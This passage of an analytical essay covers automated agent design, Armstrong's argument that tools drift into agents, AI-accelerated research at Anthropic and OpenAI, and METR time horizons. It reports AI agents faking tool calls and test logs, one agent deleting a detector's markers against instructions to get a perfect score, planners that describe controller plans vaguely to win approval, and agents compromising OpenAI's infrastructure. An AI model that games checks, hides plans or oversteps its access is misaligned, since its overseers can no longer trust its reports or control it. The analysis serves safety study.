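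The rule would have a much larger effect if it also applied to the model in training. Reinforcement learning on a 200-step task requires the model to take 200 steps, so this kind of training would have to stop. Developers could still train a predictor on written examples of agents at work. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) reports significant improvements in models trained on records of multi-step tool use that were generated directly from ordinary text. Anyone could then put such a predictor in a loop, as Tallinn proposed in 2011. But the predictor would not have practised recovering from its own mistakes, which long tasks require. Restricting how models practise would therefore probably delay strong agents more than restricting the models that write their tasks.

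## Agent designs and plans written by AI systems

Models can also write agents, or at least the scaffolding code around a trained model. A model can rewrite this code in minutes, and a test can show the same day whether the change helped.

### A model that writes agents

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, gave this job to GPT-4. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) reduces their method to a short loop, which in simpler notation is:

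```
archive = [(agent, test(agent)) for agent in known_designs]
for i in range(30):
    new_agent = write_agent(archive)
    archive.append((new_agent, test(new_agent)))
```

In each round, GPT-4 read the archive of earlier agents and their scores, described an idea for a new agent and wrote it as a single Python function. It then reviewed the design twice to check that it was new, and could try up to five times to repair code that crashed. Ordinary software ran the tests and stored the results. The agents ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 to save money.

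The archive let later designs build on earlier ones. In a run on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the third design produced several answers, refined them and combined the best. Designs from rounds 5, 11 and 12 introduced new ways of criticising an answer, and the best agent of the run combined all three.

| Test | Best hand-designed agent | Best discovered agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (score out of 100) | 65.8 | 79.4 |
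| Mathematics | 39.0% | 53.4% |
| Mixed subjects | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| Science | 31.6% | 34.6% |

The science gain is within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 didn't know enough science, which no surrounding code could fix. The mathematics agents also did well on problems from outside the search. On GSM8K, another set of mathematics questions, the best one scored 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent.

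All of these agents are weakly agentic, since each follows a set procedure to answer one question and then stops. GPT-4, which designed them, was even closer to a tool. Thirty designs with two reviews each take at least 90 requests to GPT-4. A person could have typed these in by hand, so a rule that limited GPT-4 to answering questions would hardly have slowed the work.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

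During these runs, GPT-4 got better at designing agents only by having more examples to read. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead had programming agents rewrite their own code, so that getting better at programming would also make them better at designing agents. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change.

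It begins with one simple agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can run commands and edit files:

```
for i in range(80):
    parent = choose(archive)
    idea = diagnose(parent.code, parent.test_logs)
    child = parent.rewrite_own_code(idea)
    if child.can_still_edit_code():
        archive.append((child, test(child)))
```

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it has. In a simplified version, an agent's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of working children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.1, while one that scores 30% and has none gets 0.3 and is three times as likely to be chosen. This keeps the search from concentrating on whichever agent is ahead. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents.

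Only about half of the children could still edit code, and the system discarded the others. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified problems, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were practical, such as viewing a few lines instead of a whole file, or making several attempts and having a model pick the best.

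Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The Polyglot scores here are for a sample of 50 exercises:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent writes every new version | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

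The SWE-bench score rose by 19 points when the original agent wrote every new version, compared with 30 points for the full system, so most of the gain did not depend on improving the agent that writes new versions. The other 11 points are the evidence that better agents build better agents. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that the ten-point gap on that benchmark is not just due to chance.

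Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. But the agent evolved on Polyglot, where the tests used OpenAI's o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some of the changes the search finds probably compensate for one model's weaknesses. A better model can also make elaborate code unnecessary, as the success of the 100-line mini-swe-agent suggests.

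### How the system gamed its score

Agents in a Sakana AI project sometimes wrote out a test command and a successful result as plain text, without running anything. The fake log entered the record that the agent read, so the agent later treated its change as tested. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's own account of the project, classifies this as reward hacking, though an agent that misleads itself may only be making a mistake.

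A clearer case arose when Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from faking tool calls. They put special markers in the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. They then ran the system for 150 rounds with a new score, from 0 to 2, for avoiding such fakes. One agent reached 1.67 honestly, partly by deleting invented results from its output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, although the agents' instructions had told them not to change the markers. The model still faked its tool calls, but the detector could no longer find them.

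The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this sort of cheating was more common when the code was visible. They caught it because the archive records every change. Reviewing those records works for a few hundred short edits, but would take far more labour with thousands of long ones.

### AlphaEvolve and the discovered learning rule

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, gives the model a smaller role. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. A language model proposes changes to some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct, high-ranking programs return to the database and fixed rules keep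 the population varied.

People do much of the work, including writing the problem statement and a first, usually naive, program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The search can exploit a carelessly written evaluator, for example through rounding errors or leaked test data, so Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises users to check winning programs on data not used in the search.

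Users could design agents with AlphaEvolve without changing its method. If they supplied an agent's code as the first program and a test of agent performance as the evaluator, the system would search for better agents, while the model would still only propose edits to text.

In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues published a reinforcement learning rule in *Nature* that they found through a search that used no language model. A learning rule determines how training adjusts an agent after it has seen the results of its actions. Researchers normally write the rule as a formula, but Oh and colleagues used a neural network instead. Agents learn by this network in many environments, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that the agents earn more reward. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that rules found by such methods also work in environments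 that weren't used to find them.

The four systems divide the work as follows:

| System | Goal | Memory | Choice of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Design of Agentic Systems | People choose the test | The surrounding program keeps the archive | The model chooses the next design |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | People choose the test | The program keeps the archive, and each agent's code contains its improvements | The program picks the parent, and the model picks the change |
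| AlphaEvolve | People write the evaluator | The program keeps the database | The program picks the earlier code, and the model proposes an edit |
| Discovered learning rule | People choose the environments and rewards | The rule's adjustable numbers | A fixed algorithm adjusts the numbers |

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) draws a similar boundary around the Darwin Gödel Machine. It treats the agents' code and the archive as the part that changes, and the language model and test results as outside resources. Only the search for the learning rule changed how agents are trained. That search is also the least agentic of the four, which is good evidence for the deferral argument's claim that building an agent does not require an agent.

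### Successors in 2026

Later systems let the model rewrite more of the surrounding program. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a procedure that people had written for programming tasks turned test results into instructions for the next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put this procedure into the code that the agent can edit. They then gave the system two other tasks, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot.

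The score for predicting acceptances rose from 0 to 0.71, though the starting agent scored 0 only because it did not answer in the required format. The score on the robot task rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The machine-written procedure did about as well as a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to each task by hand, which scored 0.59 and 0.35. Neither difference was statistically significant.

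In the robot task, an AI system directly wrote another agent's objective. The system practised writing rewards for walking, and was then tested on writing rewards for getting the robot's body as high as possible. It almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted version often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

The system also gave itself a persistent memory and a way to track its performance, both of which people previously had to supply. Its improved procedures also worked on a different task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, where they produced much better agents within 50 rounds, while the original procedure's median gain was zero. People still set the tests, the underlying model and, in the main experiments, how the system picked parent agents.

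Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI applied the idea to AI research. Their system, AIDE², uses one research agent to rewrite the code of another. Each new version gets a fixed budget for improving machine learning programs, other algorithms and agent software, and is graded on data it never sees. Over eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, which took two years of human work, scored 0.749. The best agent the system found also matched or beat Weco's on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which the run had not covered.

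Two of the main improvements were a search that maintained several approaches at once and a short summary that replaced the full history. The summary made the typical request to the model up to 50 times shorter. The agents also gamed their tests less. Srikanth and colleagues checked whether the agents' code for graphics chips was still faster when used in a real training program. By this measure, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-designed agent. Grading on hidden data may have helped, but the researchers could not tell which rewrites were responsible.

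For an intelligence explosion, each improved agent would also have to be better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by having a discovered agent do the rewriting in three runs of 50 steps and their human-designed agent do it in three more. The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. They call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs and the grades varied so much between them. Their work therefore shows an AI system improving an AI research agent, but it doesn't show that such improvement speeds itself up.

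Other successors change how the search learns from failures. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on comparisons across tasks and family lines, rather than on one agent's failure at one task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the highest scores for a system of this family as 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench problems and 93.3% on Polyglot. That system ran on a newer model, so the scores do not show how much the search itself has improved. The resulting agents all still work on tasks that people set, usually short ones.

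### Armstrong's argument

The people who ran these systems wanted better programs, and usually better agents. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool might lead to an agent without anyone asking for one. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best realistic plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be more capable than anyone working on the project. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan is then to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter. The plan could have this effect without this being stated, for example by copying the tool's software into another design, or by having people consult the tool so often that it is in effect running the project.

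By the usual definition, a system can devise such a plan without already being an agent, contrary to one objection. Karnofsky's program from 2011, for example, only prints the best action on a list. If the list includes "connect this program to the machinery and let it run", and the predictor gives that the highest score, the program prints it and stops. It has carried out nothing, so it is still a tool by that definition. "Want", in Armstrong's title, can simply mean that a certain kind of plan gets a high score.

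The objection still has some merit. To estimate how well an autonomous system would do over a year, the planner has to predict a year of that system's decisions. A planner that can do this accurately already has most of the ability a strong agent needs, and Tallinn's master program could supply the rest.

In the comments on the post, one commenter argued that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits the tool but not the plan. The commenter answered that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give the route to Timbuktu. That is true, but Google Maps chooses only among roads, while Armstrong's argument applies to planners whose options include building and running software. The argument's strength depends on how often building and running software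 is the best option.

### A plan for people and a plan for a controller

Suppose a city asks an AI planner how to keep its water supply within safe limits for a year. If engineers follow a written schedule, the chance of success is 60%. If the city builds an autonomous controller by connecting a copy of the planner to the sensors and valves, the chance is 80%. A planner that ranks plans only by their chance of success will recommend the controller.

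The city could exclude plans that involve a controller. It would then get the engineers' schedule, and its chance of failure would rise from 20% to 40%. If success is worth $10 million, the rule costs $2 million on average, and a rival could avoid that loss by dropping the rule. The rule also needs a filter that recognises controllers. Suppose the planner evaluates 50 variants of the controller plan, all better than the engineers' schedule, and the filter independently misses each one 5% of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and the planner will then rank a controller plan first.

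If the planner labels controller plans instead, the reader makes the choice. The 80% is only the chance of success, so the reader must also consider how bad a failure could be. Suppose the controller adds a chance *h* of an accident whose harm is 100 times the value of success. Its advantage is then 0.2 − 100*h*, which is positive only if *h* is below 0.2%. An owner who would bear a tenth of that harm would accept a risk of up to 2%. Labels therefore help a careful owner, but they will not stop an owner who can leave most of the damage to others.

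Neither measure works if the reader cannot recognise a controller in the plan, which may look like a long list of equipment, software and maintenance contracts. The reader compares 80% with 60% and approves the plan, and the city gets an agent without anyone having decided to build one.

Armstrong also suggests that a tool might conceal this part of its plan, depending on how people have programmed its preferences. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on what the planner scores. Suppose readers accept the controller plan half the time when it is described openly, and 95% of the time when it is described vaguely:

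| Plan as printed | Success if carried out | Chance of acceptance | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' schedule | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Controller, described openly | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Controller, described vaguely | 80% | 95% | 76% |

A planner that scores plans by their chance of success *if carried out* has no incentive to be vague, because both descriptions score 80%, but a planner that scores what will happen after it outputs the plan will choose the vague description. Developers can avoid creating this incentive by never scoring a plan on whether people accept it. This is hard because companies have good commercial reasons to train models on whether users were satisfied and whether their projects succeeded.

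### Requested agents and hidden optimisers

People who request an agent design know that they have an agent, and can test it and run it in isolation. This is very different from asking for a schedule or a medical treatment and receiving an answer that contains a hidden optimiser, a process that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own.

AI systems have designed agents on request many times, as in the systems above. None of the studies reports a hidden optimiser, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents their system generated. This is only weak evidence against hidden optimisers, because the researchers had asked for agents, and an extra search process in an agent's code would not look unusual. The closest observed case is the agent that removed the markers. It made an unrequested and harmful change while pursuing a score, but it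 did not create another agent.

There is better evidence that people would find a hidden optimiser hard to recognise. Srikanth and colleagues had the full code of their best agent and had designed that type of agent themselves, but they still could not say which parts improved its performance and which were left over from earlier steps. One rule in the code appears to guard against lucky scores by penalising solutions that differ too much from the other good ones. When the researchers replayed the rule on the recorded runs, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

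Researchers could test Armstrong's argument directly by asking capable models for ordinary plans in cases where an autonomous controller would do better. They could then count how many plans included an undisclosed controller, and how many of those controllers an expert reader noticed.

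## AI research inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² improved agents in experiments that lasted days or weeks. AI systems now do a large part of the everyday research at the companies that build the leading models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on it. The deferral argument assumes that tool-like systems will be good enough to speed up AI research, and the figures give some evidence of whether the systems that have done so were tool-like. Both companies sell the agents they measured, and outsiders can check few of the figures.

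### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how work at the company changed. In the early years, staff wrote all the code themselves. From 2023 they used chatbots to generate short pieces of code, which they copied into their files. Coding agents later began to edit whole files, and the latest agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

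Before the preview release of Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's shared codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. This is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's lines, and other software generated some of the remaining code. But the percentage does not measure how much Claude decided, since Claude can write all the code both for an engineer who dictates every detail of a program and for one who only describes a fault.

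In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March 2026 the company asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found that developers can overestimate such gains. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

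Anthropic also gives every new model the same programming exercise. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These numbers depend on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against treating them as speed-ups in real training. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code.

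Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Several Claude models read the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

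Anthropic had picked moments when the person could have done better. In another 127 moments, when the person's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If these rates held generally, a model would beat a researcher more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researcher's moves were weak. Hindsight may also have helped the models, because the judge could see where the person's idea had led, but nobody had tried the model's idea. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, though with 129 moments, each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points.

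### Output rose when models began to run code

The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code, not just suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work by themselves for longer. Engineers had little AI help before 2023, so the flat years before then are not evidence about AI's effect. Engineers had chatbots in 2023 and 2024, but the chatbots made no visible difference to this measure.

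Letting the model run code may matter so much because it removes a person from the loop of testing and fixing. Suppose a bug takes 15 attempts to fix. With a chatbot, the engineer copies each suggestion into a file, runs the tests and pastes the error message back. At three minutes an attempt, that takes 45 minutes. If the model runs the tests, the engineer might spend five minutes describing the bug and checking the repair, and can do other work in between. Tallinn's master program of 2011 automated the same kind of loop that engineers with chatbots carried out by hand.

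The clearest speed-up at Anthropic came after weak agents had arrived. This does not fit the simplest version of the deferral argument, in which the speed-up comes before the agents. But a count of merged lines leaves out much of what tool-like models contributed. They had already helped to produce the agents by grading answers and writing training material.

Better models could also explain the rise. Claude improved quickly at programming over the same period, so engineers might have got more from it in 2025 even if it had only made suggestions. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of AI capability began to improve faster around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Anthropic's speed test suggests that model quality matters a lot, since every model could run its code and the result still rose from 3 times to 52 times. Better models and the ability to run code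 probably each made the other more valuable. A fairer comparison would give two groups of engineers the same recent model and let only one group's copy run code.

Engineers' habits also changed, and some of the new code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they do not mean that the engineer's usual work went any faster.

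Thomas Kwa of METR, giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase the total amount of code only up to a limit. If the other work takes half of an engineer's time, that limit is double the original amount. The eightfold rise in code therefore suggests either that Claude also sped up the other work or that engineers now write much more code for each useful result. One person in the discussion described something like the second case, in which a team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

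### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI measured how often agents finish the work researchers give them, using a method explained in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). An AI agent classified each task by how long a person would have needed and by whether the attempt succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find evidence of the real outcome, and left out uncertain classifications.

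OpenAI updated the results in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these rates for tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. So the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

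Success rates also varied by type of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring is probably easier for agents because many problems show up clearly in the data, whereas code for running models has to be fast and work within a large existing system.

Leaving out the uncertain cases could change the success rate substantially. Suppose OpenAI could establish the outcome for 70 tasks out of 100, and agents completed 46% of those, or 32 tasks. The rate for all 100 could then be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. It will understate improvement if they give agents harder work each month, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly. In either case, the 46% applies only to delegated tasks, not to research as a whole.

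These agents are more than tools, since they work towards a goal over many steps, but people still correct them often. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The inclusion of human direction explains much of the difference between that description and a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day.

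Before June 2026, OpenAI's research staff worked more hours in total than their agents did. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using over $600 of computing a day at list prices, and by November some were using up to $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Researchers also ran more experiments, but OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had grown considerably too.

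### METR's time horizons

METR tests models from different companies on a fixed set of tasks, which makes the models easier to compare. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

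To find it, METR fits a curve to the results. In its usual form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 3-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The 80% time horizon of this model is therefore only 3 hours.

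The horizons of Anthropic's models have grown as follows:

| Model | Period | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The last figure was the highest that METR's tasks could then measure reliably. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in January, but METR (2026) found that even the new set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, so the recent values are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

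A 12-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long a model can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so an experienced member of staff might do a "12-hour" task in much less time. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

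The time horizon measures something close to agency. METR excludes work that people could easily split up, so solving a thousand one-hour problems does not count as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task involves debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. A model that can do this can pursue a goal through many connected steps, which is part of strong agency. But METR supplies the goal and decides when the task is finished.

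Some doublings of the time horizon are easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nearly three of the seven and a half doublings between Opus 3 and Opus 4.6 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range.

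Real research work also looks harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons that forecasters had inferred from METR's chart and a general index of capability. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to use METR's chart to forecast what agents can do in a real laboratory. However, OpenAI's internal success rates have also risen quickly, so the disagreement is more about how capable agents are now than about whether they are improving.

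*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

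### How much faster is progress?

Writing more code and finishing more tasks don't necessarily mean faster progress in AI. METR tried to measure progress directly. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

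Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

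METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also thought that other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

Outsiders cannot fully check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The assessment also used data on unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no general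 acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

An eightfold rise in code alongside a roughly twofold rise in progress fits Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

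Experts disagree about whether the acceleration will continue. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind:

| Model | What happens to research | Result |
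|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI automates more and more of the work, and each improvement speeds up the next | Productivity rises from perhaps 1.2 times the human level to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times |
| Fizzle | AI automates more and more of the work, but the results are too small to sustain further gains | Capabilities level off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | AI automates some tasks, such as coding, but not others | The remaining human tasks limit the pace |
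| Expanding pie | Further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Progress may be very fast, but people remain central |

Toner and colleagues think new evidence may not settle whether automating AI research will lead to an intelligence explosion, because each side can explain away unwelcome results. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, skeptics could blame a lack of general intelligence, while those who expected an explosion could blame a fault in the surrounding software that developers would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect an explosion can see it starting, while skeptics can reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check.

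METR's doubling has the same problem, since it could equally be an early stage of an explosion or a step towards a ceiling set by the tasks that people still have to do. However, it is evidence against the expectation that AI would make little difference to the pace of research by late 2026.

Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly AI advances from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas, and finally to setting strategy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures show rapid progress in engineering and experiments. The evidence about ideas is mixed, since Claude often improved on a researcher's choice when it was weak but rarely when it was strong.

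### What people still decide

At both companies, people still choose the goals. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Even in its automated alignment experiment, people chose the problem and the scoring method.

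OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. That share may understate the agents' role in planning, because a decision that redirects a month of work can take one sentence, while the code to carry it out can take thousands of lines.

People have also used their power to stop the work. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which a program that only answers questions could not have done by itself. The company shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In August it further restricted its new Astra model because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used by Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but staff replaced about 85% of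 the lost use with other models. Restricting one kind of model can therefore leave the total amount of research almost unchanged.

Anthropic argues that research could accelerate a great deal even if AI never learns to choose directions well. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger and fixing what breaks. If people spent nearly all their time setting directions while Claude did the rest, each person could oversee far more work. Such acceleration is plausible for a while, but Anthropic also admits that more data and computing power may not produce the judgement of a great researcher.

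Choosing a research direction may not require an agent. A predictor like the one in Karnofsky's 2011 program could rank a laboratory's proposals, and a person could then start the top-ranked project. Anthropic's next-step test already works much like this, since the model only reads a record and suggests what to do next.

METR's results also suggest that models lack judgement more than they lack agency. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which requires no action. Models that can finish many hours of programming still could not design an evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use.

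Agency may still help a model acquire that judgement. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers, but it is much harder to apply to research directions, which may take months to prove right or wrong. Gwern's point about agents that choose their own data applies here. Records of past projects seldom show what would have happened if the researchers had chosen differently, but an agent could run small projects to find out.

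If a laboratory's staff spend most of their time carrying out research, letting an agent choose the research directions would speed up the work only a little. But the gain grows as agents get faster at everything else, as does the gain from removing human approval in Drexler's research cycle. The incentive to let agents choose therefore grows too.

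## Scientist AI: a predictor meant to stay a tool, and the plan to make an agent from it

Anthropic and OpenAI gave their models more freedom to act and got more work out of them. Yoshua Bengio wanted a system that would remain a tool however capable it became. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed one, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it.

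The 2025 design has two parts. A world model produces theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If someone asks whether a drug will cure a disease, the system weighs the theories by how well they explain the data and might answer 30%. The proposal lists three uses for the system: speeding up human science, checking the actions of other AI systems, and helping researchers safely build even more intelligent successors.

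### Three components of agency

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it has all three, and the overview argues that removing any one greatly reduces the danger. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence and limit the other two.

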